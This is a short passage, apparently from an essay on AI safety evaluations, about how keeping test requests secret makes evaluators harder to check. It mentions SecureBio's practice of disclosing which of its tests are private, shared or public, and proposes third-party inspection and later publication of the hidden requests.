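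Secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check, because readers who can't see the requests can't tell whether they were fair or whether some were harmless. SecureBio partly addresses this by disclosing which of its tests are private, which it shares and which are public. An evaluator could also let a second evaluator or a government institute inspect the hidden requests, and publish them once it stops using them.
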